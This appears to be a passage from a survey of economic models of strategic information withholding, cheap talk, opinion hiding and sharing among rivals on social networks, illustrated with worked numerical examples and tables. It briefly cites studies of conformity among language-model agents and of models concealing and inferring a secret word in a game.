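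## Withholding to stop information from spreading further

An intermediary can do harm by passing evidence on when everyone who sees it also acts on it. In Squintani's model, only the agent at the end of the path makes a decision, so the harm comes from withholding evidence.

Gieczewski models this with a state between −1 and 1 that averages zero. At the start, some agents may obtain proof of the state, but with probability 1 − γ₀ nobody does. In each period, at most one randomly chosen agent gets a chance to contact a randomly chosen neighbour. If she has the proof, she can show it to him, and he can show it to others later. If she shows him nothing, he does not know she had the chance. In every period, each agent also chooses an action that the others cannot observe. An agent's loss is the usual squared loss, summed over everyone's actions and over time, with less weight on later periods.

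An agent who has the proof can feign ignorance, like the informed sender in Dye's model, and here she may also simply have had no chance to show it. (She could not do this in Buhai's model, where everyone knows that the record exists and who holds it.)

### Short-sighted agents

Suppose first that agents care only about the current period. Agent i has proof of the state θ and meets agent j, who estimates it at x. Let g be b_j − b_i, the amount by which his bias exceeds hers. If she shows him nothing, his action misses her ideal by x − θ + g. If she shows him the proof, it misses by g. Her gain from showing it is therefore

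(x − θ + g)² − g² = (θ − x)(θ − x − 2g).

She hides the states between x and x + 2g, as in Squintani's condition for one expert and one decision maker. In those states, the proof would move his action the wrong way without correcting a large enough mistake.

When information is scarce (γ₀ is close to zero), silence reveals little and x stays close to zero. Her gain in state 1 is then 1 − 2(b_j − b_i), so she informs him if b_j is below b_i + 1/2. In state −1, she informs him if b_j is above b_i − 1/2.

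Short-sighted agents can spread the truth a long way under this rule. In state 1, an agent informs agents whose biases are slightly higher than her own, they inform agents with slightly higher biases still, and so on. If the state is 1 or −1, the evidence reaches every agent as long as the network is *well-connected*. A network is well-connected if every range of biases of a certain width contains some agents, and those agents can all reach one another without going through anyone outside the range. The required width is close to 1/2 when information is scarce.

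### Why moderate facts spread further than extreme ones

When biases are far apart, agents show each other only what suits them. Gieczewski gives an example with four agents, all linked to one another, whose biases are more than 0.8 apart. The state is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, and someone obtains the proof with probability 0.75. Suppose that at most one agent obtains it, and that each is equally likely to do so.

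Agent 4 has the highest bias, so the others want to lower her estimate. They show her the proof if the state is below her estimate and hide it if the state is above. If she hears nothing for a long time, she concludes that the state is probably high. Her estimate, x, settles at the average state given that she has heard nothing. When the state is below x, she remains uninformed only if nobody has the proof, which has probability 0.25. When the state is above x, she remains uninformed unless she obtains the proof herself, so she stays uninformed with probability 0.81. These probabilities give x = 0.29. By the same reasoning, agent 1, who has the lowest bias, ends up with an estimate of −0.29.

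Beliefs therefore drift towards people's own biases, even though the evidence others send them points the other way. In Gieczewski's example of a country in turmoil, a dissident feels vindicated when she meets a government supporter who has no evidence to show in the government's favour.

This drift allows moderate facts to spread. Suppose the state is 0.1. Everyone wants to show the proof to agent 4, to bring her estimate down from 0.29, and to agent 1, to bring his up from −0.29. Once both have it, agent 4 will show it to anyone in between whose estimate is below 0.1, and agent 1 will show it to anyone in between whose estimate is above it. So if one agent has the proof, all four eventually see it.

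If the state is 0.8, by contrast, the proof travels only from agents with higher biases to agents with lower ones.

| | Chance of learning a state of 0.1 | Chance of learning a state of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (lowest bias) | 75% | 75% |
| Agent 2 | 75% | 56% |
| Agent 3 | 75% | 38% |
| Agent 4 (highest bias) | 75% | 19% |

Extreme facts spread less even though ignorance of them leads to the largest mistakes. Gieczewski infers that misconceptions are more likely to persist on questions where a conclusive answer would shift everyone's beliefs in the same direction. Balanced evidence also spreads less if people can break it up and share only the parts that suit them.

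As γ₀ approaches one, agents become so suspicious of silence that nearly every state becomes known to everyone, provided the agents with the highest and lowest biases are linked to all the others. In *Revealing information*, Allmis, Pin and Vega Redondo (2026) also find that an informed trader shares moderate news and withholds extreme news, but in their model she does so because extreme news is worth most to a trader with few competitors.

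### When agents look further ahead

An agent who cares about the future has to consider whom her neighbour will tell. Suppose the state is either 1 or −1 and information is scarce. State 1 might represent a video of the president taking bribes, and an agent's action might be how strongly he protests. In state 1, agent i gains 1 − 2(b_j − b_i) in each period from agent j knowing the truth, whether he learned it from her or from someone else.

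In Gieczewski's first example, agents 1, 2 and 3 have biases of 0, 1 and 1.6, and only agent 2 has the video. Agent 2 has a link to agent 3, who has a link to agent 1, but agents 1 and 2 have no link. In another example, the biases are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, only agent 1 has the video, and the agents form a line in numerical order.

| Biases | Who has the video | Action she wants from everyone | Who might learn | His action before and after | Her gain |
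|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1.6 | Agent 2 | 2 | Agent 3 | 1.6, then 2.6 | −0.2 |
| 0, 1, 1.6 | Agent 2 | 2 | Agent 1 | 0, then 1 | 3.0 |
| 0, 0.4, 0.8 | Agent 1 | 1 | Agent 2 | 0.4, then 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0.4, 0.8 | Agent 1 | 1 | Agent 3 | 0.8, then 1.8 | −0.6 |

With biases of 0, 1 and 1.6, agent 2 would rather agent 3 never saw the video, because he would protest too much. But he would certainly show it to agent 1, who protests far less than she wants. She loses 0.2 when agent 3 sees it and gains 3 when agent 1 does, so she sends it to agent 3. The loss starts at once and the gain only when agent 3 next contacts agent 1, but this would change her decision only if she were so impatient that the delay reduced the value of the gain to less than a fifteenth.

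When agents 1, 2 and 3 have biases of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, agent 1 would gain 0.2 if only agent 2 saw the video. But agent 2 would then show it to agent 3, since he would also gain 0.2 by doing so, and agent 1 would lose 0.6 as a result. She would lose 0.4 overall, so she withholds the video. If she were short-sighted, she would show it to agent 2, and all three would learn the truth.

If agents 1 and 2 in the first example could communicate directly, agent 2 would send agent 1 the video and leave agent 3 out. But in the example with the smaller biases, a direct link between agents 1 and 3 would change nothing, because agent 1 does not want agent 3 to know. As networks become denser, agents need intermediaries they dislike less often, but they still have reason to withhold information that their friends might pass on.

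### How like-minded segments form

In a dense network, agents must consider informing groups rather than individuals. Suppose six agents, all linked to one another, have biases of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and the state is 1. Agent 3 would gain 0.4 if only agent 4 learned the truth. But agent 4 would tell agents 5 and 6, and agent 3 would lose 0.2 from agent 5 learning it and 0.8 from agent 6. She therefore keeps the evidence from all three and shares it only with agents 1 and 2.

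Agent 4 would also rather not inform agent 6, but if she informs agent 5, he will tell agent 6. She gains 0.4 from agent 5 and loses 0.2 from agent 6, so she informs them both. Agents 4, 5 and 6 form what Gieczewski calls a *segment*, a group that shares all its information internally. Agents 1, 2 and 3 form another.

Adding up the gains from each member shows that agent i wants to inform a group if the group's average bias is below b_i + 1/2. This condition determines the borders between segments. For state 1, the procedure starts with the agent who has the highest bias and works down. Each agent joins the current segment if the average bias of the members above her is less than her own bias plus 1/2, and otherwise she starts a new segment. In the example, agent 5 joins because the average of 1.5 is below her threshold of 1.7, and agent 4 joins because 1.35 is below 1.4. Agent 3 starts a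 new segment because 1.2 is above 1.1. For state −1, the same procedure starts from the lowest bias and works up, and in this example it gives the same two segments.

Evidence of state 1 spreads within the segment of the agent who obtains it and to all the segments below, while evidence of state −1 spreads upwards. If exactly one of the six agents obtains the evidence, and each is equally likely to, an average of 4.5 eventually learn the state. If all the agents were short-sighted, all six would learn it, since neighbouring biases differ by less than 1/2.

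When biases are spread roughly evenly, each segment covers a range of about 1, so a population whose biases span a range of 4 splits into about four segments. In state 1, a short-sighted agent would inform a single neighbour whose bias is at most 1/2 above its own. A segment can be twice that wide because its average bias is only 1/2 above its lowest.

Adding links to a well-connected network does not change who eventually learns the state, which depends only on the agents' biases and on who has the proof at the start. The requirements for a network to be well-connected do not seem very demanding. Gieczewski calculates that, with 320 million people whose biases span a range of 4, at least 99 per cent of random networks are well-connected if people have 404 links on average, or about 101 if they link only to those with similar biases. For comparison, the average American Facebook user had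 338 friends in 2014.

Before anyone has evidence, all agents would prefer to commit to acting short-sightedly. In the six-agent example, whenever someone obtains the proof, foresight leaves on average 1.5 more agents ignorant in the long run. Since the variance of the state is 1, this raises every agent's expected loss per period by about 1.5γ₀.

Moderate facts still spread to everyone when agents have foresight. If the state can take any value and the distributions of states and biases are both symmetric, everybody learns the state when it falls within some range around zero, though that range may be small.

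### When links are sparse

In a tree, the details of the network matter much more. If only one agent obtains the proof, the others' behaviour can be worked out backwards from the ends of the branches. In state 1, an agent informs a neighbour if the average bias of that neighbour and everyone else who would learn as a result is below her own bias plus 1/2.

Gieczewski gives an example in which agent 2, whose bias is 1, has the proof and is linked to agents 3 and 4. She would inform agent 3, whose bias is 1.4, if he kept the proof to himself. But he would tell agent 5, whose bias is 1.8. The average bias of agents 3 and 5 is 1.6, so she does not inform agent 3. Agent 4 has a bias of 1.6, and she would rather he alone did not know. But he would tell agent 1, whose bias is 0.95, and not agent 6, whose bias is 2.2. The average bias of agents 4 and 1 is 1.275, so she informs agent 4.

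If agent 6 were slightly more moderate, with a bias of 2.05, agent 4 would tell him too. This would raise the average on that branch to 1.53, so agent 2 would tell nobody, and agents 1 and 4 would never learn the truth.

### What the segments depend on

Gieczewski proves that the segments are the only equilibrium outcome in well-connected networks when information is scarce and agents are patient, under two further assumptions. *Mutual observability* means that agents who know the state can always see who else knows it. The *activity rule* ends all communication once every agent who knows the state has declined a set number of chances to tell each uninformed neighbour. The count restarts whenever another agent learns the state. Agents can therefore keep the evidence within a group by staying silent for long enough.

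Without these assumptions, the same segments can still arise if agents care only about the long run, but so can other outcomes. Suppose two agents have the proof and both want to keep it from a higher segment. If each expects the other to leak it, neither can prevent the leak by staying silent. Each may then leak it too, so that it reaches the people she does want to inform sooner. Everyone in their own segment would prefer that both kept quiet. A third agent in that segment who alone had the proof might tell nobody, for fear of setting off such leaks.

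Whether an agent passes on information can also depend on who informed her. Suppose agents 4 and 5, both with a bias of 3, join the agents with biases of 0, 1 and 1.6. Both new agents can inform agent 2, but only agent 4 can also inform agent 1. If agent 2 learns the state from agent 5, she tells agent 3 in order to reach agent 1. If she learns it from agent 4, she has no reason to tell agent 3, because agent 4 will inform agent 1 anyway.

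Agent 4 wants agent 3 to know as well, so he may pretend to agent 2 that he has no evidence. Suppose that when he has evidence, there is a 90 per cent chance that agent 5 has it too. Telling agent 2 is worth 5 to him in each period. If he stays silent, there is a 90 per cent chance that she hears from agent 5, concludes that agent 4 probably knows nothing, and tells agent 3. Silence is worth 0.9 × (5 + 3.8), or about 7.9, so he stays silent even though he wants her to know.

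The results also depend on agents being able to choose whom to tell. If they had to share their evidence with all their neighbours or none, short-sighted agents might share more, because they could not leave out the few neighbours they disagreed with. Far-sighted agents might share less, because they could not keep the evidence from people who would spread it too far. Gieczewski also expects less sharing if the evidence comes in many small pieces, because no single piece would correct a large enough mistake to be worth showing to someone with a much higher or lower bias.

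### Repeated cheap talk

Onward sharing also matters when agents can lie. *Dynamics of strategic information transmission in social networks* (Foerster, 2019) extends the model of Galeotti and colleagues to repeated conversations on a network. In each period, one randomly chosen agent sends private messages to her neighbours. She can report other agents' signals as well as her own, and she names the source of each. The agents act only after all communication ends.

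A short-sighted agent faces the same truth-telling condition as in that model. Her bias can differ from her neighbour's by at most 1/(2(m + 2)), where m is the number of signals he will hold afterwards. She almost always has to report either everything he does not know or nothing, because any signals she left out would affect her view of the state but not his, which could tempt her to lie about the rest.

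The order in which agents speak can therefore determine how much they learn. In one of Foerster's examples, four agents form a line. Agent 1 has a bias of 0.1 and the others have none. Agents 1 and 2 can be honest with each other only while they hold at most three signals between them. If agent 1 speaks first, followed by agent 3 and then agent 2, agent 1 ends up with three signals and the others with all four. If agent 4 speaks first, followed by agent 3 and then agent 2, agent 2 already has three signals before she exchanges anything with agent 1, so agent 1 learns nothing and the others never learn agent 1's signal. The four agents' residual variances add up to 0.117 in the first case and 0.156 in the second.

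An agent may therefore hold back a signal temporarily so that more information gets through. Foerster considers a line of four agents with biases of 0.05, 0, 0.1 and 0.05, where only agent 2 is short-sighted. Agent 2 will not be honest with agent 3 if agent 3 would then have all four signals. If agent 4 waits to share a signal until agent 2 has passed on her own and agent 1's, every agent eventually learns all four signals.

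When n agents talk only once and directly, as in the model of Galeotti and colleagues, they can all learn everything only if no two biases differ by more than 1/(2(n + 2)). When short-sighted agents can pass on what they hear, only neighbours along some tree within the network need to have biases this close. For far-sighted agents, it is enough that, for each of an agent's neighbours in the tree, her bias is within the same limit of the average bias of everyone she can reach through that neighbour. The average matters because a lie to one neighbour would spread to everyone beyond him.

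Foresight can increase or reduce how much information agents share. With four agents, the largest difference in bias that allows honesty is 0.083. If the agents form a line with biases 0.067 apart, short-sighted agents all learn everything, but far-sighted agents do not, because the bias of the agent at each end is 0.133 from the average of the other three. If the biases along the line are instead 0, 0.05, −0.05 and 0, short-sighted agents in the middle cannot be honest with each other, because their biases differ by 0.1. Far-sighted agents can, because each middle agent's bias is only 0.075 from the average of the two agents on the other side.

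Foerster concludes that short-sighted agents tend to do better, especially in a well-designed network. The suggested design is a line ordered by bias, the same network Squintani recommends for evidence. On such a line, far-sighted agents' biases need to be much closer together as the group grows. With ten evenly spaced agents, everyone can learn everything if neighbouring biases are at most 0.042 apart when agents are short-sighted, or 0.008 apart when they are far-sighted.

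Speaking in public can also be worse than speaking in private when people can pass messages on. In another of Foerster's examples, three agents with biases of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are all linked. In private, agents 1 and 3 can communicate honestly through agent 2. If each message must go to both listeners, agent 1 must also address agent 3 directly, and the average bias of her audience is 0.15 above her own. Honest communication allows a gap of at most 0.125, even when both listeners hold only their own signals.

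### Forwarding messages that people doubt

Liu (2025), in *When Truth Does Not Take on Its Shoes*, models the spread of messages that may be false. People who receive a message in a chatroom of friends or relatives first approve of it, stay silent or openly disapprove, and then decide whether to forward it to a chatroom of their own. The chatrooms form a tree, so nobody receives the message twice.

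When people respond to a message, they want to express their own belief but also to stay close to what they think the others in the room believe. Suppose someone thinks the message has a 10 per cent chance of being true. If she gives equal weight to her own view and the others', she disapproves only if she thinks their average estimate is below 40 per cent, and otherwise stays silent. If she gives the others' view twice the weight of her own, she disapproves only if she thinks their average is below 32.5 per cent. If she thinks it is above 87.5 per cent, she openly approves of the message even though she thinks it is very likely false.

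People forward the message if few enough others disapproved and if they expect it to bring their recipients' broader views closer to their own. For example, a message about a party leader's scandal might affect views on whether the party is fit to govern. Liu considers a sender who thinks a broader claim is 70 per cent likely to be true, and two recipients who put it at 90 and 20 per cent. The message would raise the recipients' estimates to about 95 and 33 per cent. The sender forwards it because the second recipient would move closer by more than the first would move away. With three recipients at 90 per cent and one at 20, the sender would withhold it to avoid making like-minded friends more extreme.

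In an example with ten people, eight doubt the message and only one strongly believes it, but it still reaches every chatroom. Two of the doubters stay silent because others in their room find the message more credible than they do. They then forward it to people who are even more sceptical, because it would bring those people's broader views closer to their own. Four of the recipients openly disapprove, but by then there is no further forwarding to prevent. If one of these four had received the message first, she would not have forwarded it to anyone.

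People in Liu's model consider only their immediate recipients when they decide whether to forward a message, whereas Gieczewski's far-sighted agents also consider whom those recipients will tell.

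## Hiding opinions from neighbours who draw no inference from silence

When the adviser hides an audit, her colleague wonders why she said nothing, and his suspicion limits what she can gain. But a listener who updates by a fixed rule responds only to the opinions he can see, so nobody loses credibility by hiding an opinion from him.

In *Strategic disclosure of opinions on a social network*, Grandi, Lorini and Perrussel (2016) study neighbours who draw no inference from silence, using what they call *games of influence*. They developed the work further with Arianna Novaro in a 2017 paper of the same title. In these games, agents hold opinions, and each has a goal for what others will come to think, but there is no true state for anyone to discover.

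### The unanimity rule

Agent i's *private opinion* on an issue p is 1 if i believes p and 0 if not. Its *visibility* is 1 if i shows the opinion and 0 if i hides it. Agents cannot lie, so other agents see either i's real opinion or nothing. A network records who listens to whom, and listening need not be mutual.

In each round, agents first choose whether to show or hide their opinions, and then all update at the same time using the opinions then visible. Under the *unanimity rule*, an agent changes his opinion only if at least one person he listens to shows an opinion and everyone he listens to who shows one disagrees with him.

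Suppose i holds 0 and listens to j, who holds 1, and k, who holds 0.

| j | k | i's next opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Shows 1 | Shows 0 | 0 |
| Shows 1 | Hides | 1 |
| Hides | Shows 0 | 0 |
| Hides | Hides | 0 |

If j speaks, k's choice to speak or stay silent determines what i will think. She should speak if she wants i to go on rejecting p, because her opinion alone will keep him from accepting it, however many others say they believe p. But she may want i to accept p despite her own doubts, like a manager who privately doubts a project but needs a colleague to support it. In that case she should hide her opinion and let j persuade him.

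### Hiding an opinion that is about to change

An agent who wants others to share her opinion may still have reason to hide it, as Grandi and colleagues show with an example in the 2017 paper. Four agents form a line, in which agent 2 listens to agent 1, agent 3 to agent 2, and agent 4 to agent 3. Agent 2 wants agent 4 to end up following her opinion, whatever it is. Agent 1 always speaks. Agent 3 also speaks, except when agents 1, 2 and 3 all agree.

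| | Opinions of agents 1 to 4 if agent 2 always speaks | Opinions if agent 2 hides in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| After one round | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After two rounds | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If agent 2 speaks in the first round, she passes her 1 to agent 3 while she adopts agent 1's 0. Her old opinion reaches agent 4 a round later. By then the first three agents agree, so agent 3 goes silent and agent 4 keeps the 1 permanently. If agent 2 hides her opinion in the first round, she never spreads the 1 she is about to give up.

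The example depends on agent 3 going silent at exactly the wrong moment, and Grandi and colleagues give him no goal that would explain his silence. The example proves that always speaking is not the best response to every possible behaviour, but it does not prove that agents with sensible goals would often need to hide their opinions.

### Writing goals in temporal logic

The agents' goals concern how opinions develop, so Grandi and colleagues write them in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Let op(i, p) mean that agent i believes p. The operator X means "in the next round", F means "at some point", and G means "from now on". With three agents, "eventually all agree on p" becomes

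F(op(1, p) ∧ op(2, p) ∧ op(3, p)).

This goal is met even if the agreement lasts for only one round. Writing FG instead of F requires it to last. Agent 2's goal in the line of four is

FG[(op(2, p) → X op(4, p)) ∧ (¬op(2, p) → X ¬op(4, p))].

In words, from some round onwards, agent 4 always holds in the next round the opinion that agent 2 holds now.

An agent either achieves such a goal or fails. So, unlike an agent with a squared loss, she cannot trade a small loss with one listener for a larger gain with another.

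### What an agent can guarantee

A *winning strategy* achieves an agent's goal whatever the others do. Suppose Ann believes p, while Bob and Jesse do not. Bob listens only to Ann, and Jesse listens to both. Ann wants Jesse to believe p permanently, and can guarantee this by always stating her opinion. Bob believes p after one round, because he hears nobody else. Jesse believes it after two rounds at the latest, since by then Bob can only agree with Ann or hide his opinion.

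If Jesse listened only to Bob, Ann could no longer guarantee anything, because Bob could hide his opinion. If Jesse listened to Ann and to a stranger who rejects p and pays no attention to Ann, the stranger could block Ann for ever by speaking. The 2016 paper shows that an agent can guarantee a goal about other people's opinions from every starting point only if she has exclusive control over those opinions. She can never guarantee a goal that requires someone else to show or hide an opinion, because each agent always makes that choice for themselves.

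The 2017 paper finds that an agent can guarantee a more modest goal in some networks. If nobody listens to more than one person and the network has no loops, any agent can reach lasting agreement with her direct listeners by always speaking. An agent at the top of such a network, who listens to nobody, never changes her mind. The opinions below her therefore settle one level at a time, and each listener ends up copying the person above.

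### Equilibria in which silence helps

When the network contains a loop, speaking can prevent agreement even if everyone wants it. Suppose two agents listen only to each other, hold opposite opinions and want to reach a consensus on either view. If both always speak, each adopts the other's opinion, and they swap opinions for ever. If both hide their opinions, neither changes. They agree only if one speaks while the other hides. The 2017 paper shows that an equilibrium of this kind always exists, but the agents still have to work out who will speak.

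In larger groups, hiding can reverse the outcome. The 2016 paper considers agents who all listen to one another and all want everyone else to believe p. In one equilibrium, believers speak and doubters hide their opinions. With one believer and nine doubters, each doubter hears one opinion in favour and none against, so all ten believe p after one round. If the doubters had spoken, the believer would have heard only disagreement and each doubter would have heard eight others agree with them, so all ten would have rejected p.

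The 2016 paper defines equilibrium by worst cases rather than probabilities. An agent who cannot tell which of several situations she is in judges a strategy by the worst result it could bring in any of them.

### The cost of checking a strategy

On one issue, an agent holds opinion 1 or 0 and either shows or hides it, so she can be in four conditions. Ten agents therefore have 4¹⁰ possible combinations, more than a million. A *memoryless* strategy specifies what to do in each combination, regardless of how the group reached it.

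Grandi and colleagues show that checking whether given memoryless strategies form an equilibrium is in the complexity class PSPACE. This means the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, although the time may grow exponentially. The input here includes the strategies, which can be very long.

The 2017 paper also allows strategies that depend on the whole history. It shows that deciding whether an agent has a winning strategy takes at most exponential time, and that deciding whether an equilibrium exists or is unique takes at most triply exponential time (an exponential of an exponential of an exponential). Faster methods may exist, since neither paper proves that these problems require this much time.

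Agents might instead learn what to reveal by trial and error, as in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Strategic Belief Revelation with Social Influence* (Shepherd and Goldsmith, 2020). Agents in the games of influence show an opinion to everyone or to nobody, but Shepherd and Goldsmith's agents choose which neighbours see which opinions. They can also cut links, and they may prefer neighbours who agree with them, neighbours who disagree, or a mixture. In preliminary tests with 20 agents, a single learner clearly outperformed hand-written rules after about 50 training runs, but only when no new links could form. Otherwise, its advantage was probably not statistically significant.

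### What a suspicious listener would do

In the equilibrium with nine doubters, everyone who hides rejects p. A listener who knew the others' strategies and applied Bayes' rule would therefore learn as much from their silence as from their opinions. He would know that nine out of ten people reject p, so hiding would achieve nothing. Silence could still mislead him, as in Dye's model, if people were sometimes silent for reasons other than hiding an opinion.

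The logic for knowledge in the 2016 paper leaves out inferences from silence, so an agent knows someone else's opinion only if it is visible, even when the other's behaviour makes it obvious. The 2017 paper assumes, for simplicity, that agents know all opinions, including hidden ones, when they choose their strategies, but listeners still update only on the visible ones. Grandi and colleagues therefore suggest that hiding an opinion could also mean choosing not to use one's influence, and revealing it could mean trying to persuade.

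### Exaggerating to listeners who average

Listeners' suspicion affects exaggeration as well as silence. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) compares trusting and suspicious listeners in a single model. Opinions range from −1 to 1 and are initially independent, with an average of zero. In each round, everyone must send the same message to all their listeners, so nobody can stay silent. A listener's new opinion is a weighted average of his own opinion and what he believes his neighbours' opinions are. Each speaker wants her listeners' new opinions to be as close as possible to her own.

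Suppose every listener gives half the weight to his own opinion and a quarter to each of two speakers. Everything else he takes into account averages zero, so a speaker whose opinion is 0.2 would like him to think that it is 0.8. Her *exaggeration factor* is 4. In general, if w_k is the weight that listener k gives to her message, the factor is

ξ = Σw_k / Σw_k².

Speakers with less influence over their listeners therefore exaggerate more. How much they care about persuading makes no difference, as long as they care at all, because the model includes no penalty for misreporting.

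Naive listeners take messages at face value, so the speaker reports four times her opinion, up to the end of the scale. Bayesian listeners expect this exaggeration and do not believe exact figures, so she can credibly report only which interval contains her opinion, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The table assumes that all opinions are equally likely at first and that speakers use three stances: for, neutral and against.

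| Speaker's opinion | What a naive listener believes | What a Bayesian listener believes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.53 |

The neutral stance covers only opinions between −1/15 and 1/15. A speaker at the upper boundary would like to convey 4/15, midway between the 0 that the neutral stance conveys and the 8/15 that the favourable stance conveys. More stances would add little, because everyone with an opinion above 0.072 would still choose the most favourable one. The model thus explains why public positions can be close to yes or no even when private opinions vary continuously. Grandi and colleagues instead assume yes-or-no opinions.

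Munif and colleagues simulated repeated conversations on a network of friendships among 34 members of a university karate club that had split into two factions. They used the same random starting opinions each time and changed only how people communicated. With honest messages, the members reached a moderate consensus. With exaggeration and naive listeners, they all ended up at the same extreme. With suspicious, Bayesian listeners and five stances, they stayed polarised, but short of either extreme.

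These listeners are not fully Bayesian after the first round, because they and the speakers keep interpreting each stance using the initial distribution of opinions, even as opinions change and become correlated.

A later paper, *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026), takes the rules for choosing stances as given and examines when a group will keep a shared stance whatever outsiders do. With two opposite stances and a boundary midway between them, each member must give at least half the weight to others in the group. Under the unanimity rule, one ally who always speaks is enough.

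### People and software agents

There are good reasons to treat people as naive listeners. In experiments, they are often not sceptical enough about withheld evidence, and most people could not work out what everyone in a network knows. *Networks* (2016), a survey of the economics of networks, cites field experiments in which people's behaviour fits averaging better than Bayesian updating. According to *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017), averaging also leads to the right answer in large networks where nobody has too much influence, much as rational learning does. But that result does not cover neighbours who choose what to hide, and evidence that people average the opinions they see does not establish how they interpret hidden ones.

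The assumption that listeners are Bayesian is most plausible when people know one another's aims and expect to hear something. If a politician normally comments on every budget, people are likely to notice when she says nothing about one. Real discussion also seems to involve more than a fixed updating rule. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) fits an updating rule with fixed weights to group discussions and finds that it describes groups of language models better than groups of people.

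Simple software agents follow fixed rules by design, although a programmer could also write a rule that treats a missing report as bad news. Fixed rules may also describe language models that receive little context. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), each model receives a list of the other agents' opinions and picks one to support, with no memory of earlier rounds. If someone removed an opinion from the list, the model could not compare the list with an earlier one.

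Language models can infer hidden information when the task calls for it. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) tests them in a game where all players but one, the chameleon, know a secret word. The others try to identify the chameleon without giving the word away. Models playing the chameleon could often infer the word from what the others said. The others revealed so much that they won less often than if they had said nothing informative, which would have won them 23 per cent of games. Because the chameleon had the others' answers to work from, the game does not test whether a model would become suspicious of a player who said nothing.

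## Sharing with rivals, and how repeated dealings sustain it

Agents in the games of influence hide opinions to change what others think. Holders of rival information, such as news of a job vacancy, have a different reason for secrecy, because the information loses value as others learn it. Ganglmair and Holcomb (2026) point out in *When Goliath Shares with David* that competitors in steelmaking, research and finance still routinely share valuable information. A competitor may share because she hopes to get something back, cares about the person she tells, or expects the news to change how a rival behaves.

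### Passing an idea back and forth

Stein (2008) modelled competitors who share ideas in the hope of getting improvements back. Two firms make the same product, and one has an idea that lowers the cost of making it. If it shares the idea, the second firm finds an improvement with probability p, and can keep it or pass it back. The first firm may then improve on that, and so on. The conversation ends when either firm fails to find an improvement or keeps one to itself.

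The product sells for 1, and a firm with n ideas can make it for βⁿ, where β is between 0 and 1, so each idea saves less than the one before. A fraction θ of each firm's customers could also buy from the other firm. Competition for these customers pushes the price down to the less efficient firm's cost, so the more efficient firm earns only the difference in costs on each sale to them. Each firm earns the full margin, 1 − βⁿ, on sales to its other customers.

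Suppose a firm has t ideas and its rival has all but the latest. If it passes the latest one on, it loses a cost advantage worth θβᵗ⁻¹(1 − β). If both firms go on sharing, it can expect further savings on its other customers worth (1 − θ)pβᵗ(1 − β)/(1 − pβ). The expected savings are at least as large as the loss if

pβ ≥ θ.

Both amounts shrink by the factor β with every idea, so the condition is the same throughout the conversation.

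For example, let p be 0.5, β be 0.95 and θ be 0.1. The first idea lowers the cost from 1 to 0.95. Passing it on costs the firm 0.005 per customer in lost advantage and brings expected savings of 0.041.

The exchange works because neither firm can find the next improvement without hearing the last idea. If the rival could make progress unaided, the first firm would do better to pass on a useless idea, since the rival would discover this only after the conversation, too late to retaliate. Even when each firm needs the other's ideas, there is always another equilibrium in which neither shares, because a firm that expects its rival to keep any improvement will keep its own first idea.

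### How far ideas travel

Stein also places the firms along a line, where each competes only with the firms next to it. After the first two have talked, the second can start a conversation with the third. It now has k ideas, and the latest version contains all of them, so it would give away its whole advantage at once. It starts the conversation only if

(1 − θ)pβᵏ(1 − β)/(1 − pβ) ≥ θ(1 − βᵏ).

With the numbers above, this holds for up to six ideas. If a conversation ends with seven or more, the idea goes no further.

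| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ideas after the first conversation | 2 | 5 |
| Most ideas a firm will take to a new neighbour | 6 | 17 |
| Average number of further conversations | 6 | 4.25 |

More inventive firms are willing to take more ideas to a new neighbour, but they reach the limit sooner. Crude ideas therefore tend to spread far, while well-developed ones stay among the few firms that worked on them.

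In a laboratory experiment, Ganglmair and Holcomb tested the difference between starting an exchange and continuing one by giving one player a head start of several ideas. When the head start was larger than the theoretical limit, the share of players with the head start who began an exchange fell from 94.7 to 64.4 per cent. Most of the fall came from people who were generally reluctant to share. Only 37 per cent of them began an exchange when the head start was largest. Once an exchange had begun, the size of the head start did not predict whether anyone would break it off.

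The best predictor of whether a player started sharing was whether they expected the other to reciprocate. *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information* (Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung, 2019), which reports an earlier experiment, found that beliefs about a rival's intentions mattered more than the rival's ability to produce new ideas. This fits a game in which sharing and silence are both equilibria, because the players' expectations then determine which one occurs.

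### A friend's need and a friend's discretion

In *Circles of Trust*, people share rival information because they care about their friends, but those friends have other friends, which complicates sharing. An early version of the paper, by Persson and colleagues, illustrates this with a vacancy that is worth 1/(5 + n) to each of the n people who know about it. Each person also counts one fifth of a friend's payoff as her own, and one twenty-fifth of the payoff of a friend's friend.

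Suppose agent 1 hears of the vacancy, and her only friend is agent 2. If she keeps it to herself, her payoff is 1/6, or 0.167. If she tells him, it is 1.2/7, or 0.171, so she does.

Now suppose agent 2 has another friend, agent 3. If agent 2 knew, he would tell agent 3, because doing so would raise his payoff from 0.171 to 0.175. Agent 1 cares much less about agent 3, and her payoff would be 0.155 if all three knew. She therefore tells nobody, although she would still like agent 2 to know.

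If agent 3 has a friend, agent 4, agent 3 would pass the news on. Agent 2 then no longer wants to tell agent 3, because his own payoff would fall to 0.160 if all four knew. Agent 1 can therefore trust agent 2 again, and she tells him.

| People in the line | Agent 1's payoff if she keeps quiet | Agent 1's payoff if she tells agent 2 | Who ends up knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.171 | Agents 1 and 2 |
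| 3 | 0.167 | 0.155 | Agent 1 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.171 | Agents 1 and 2 |

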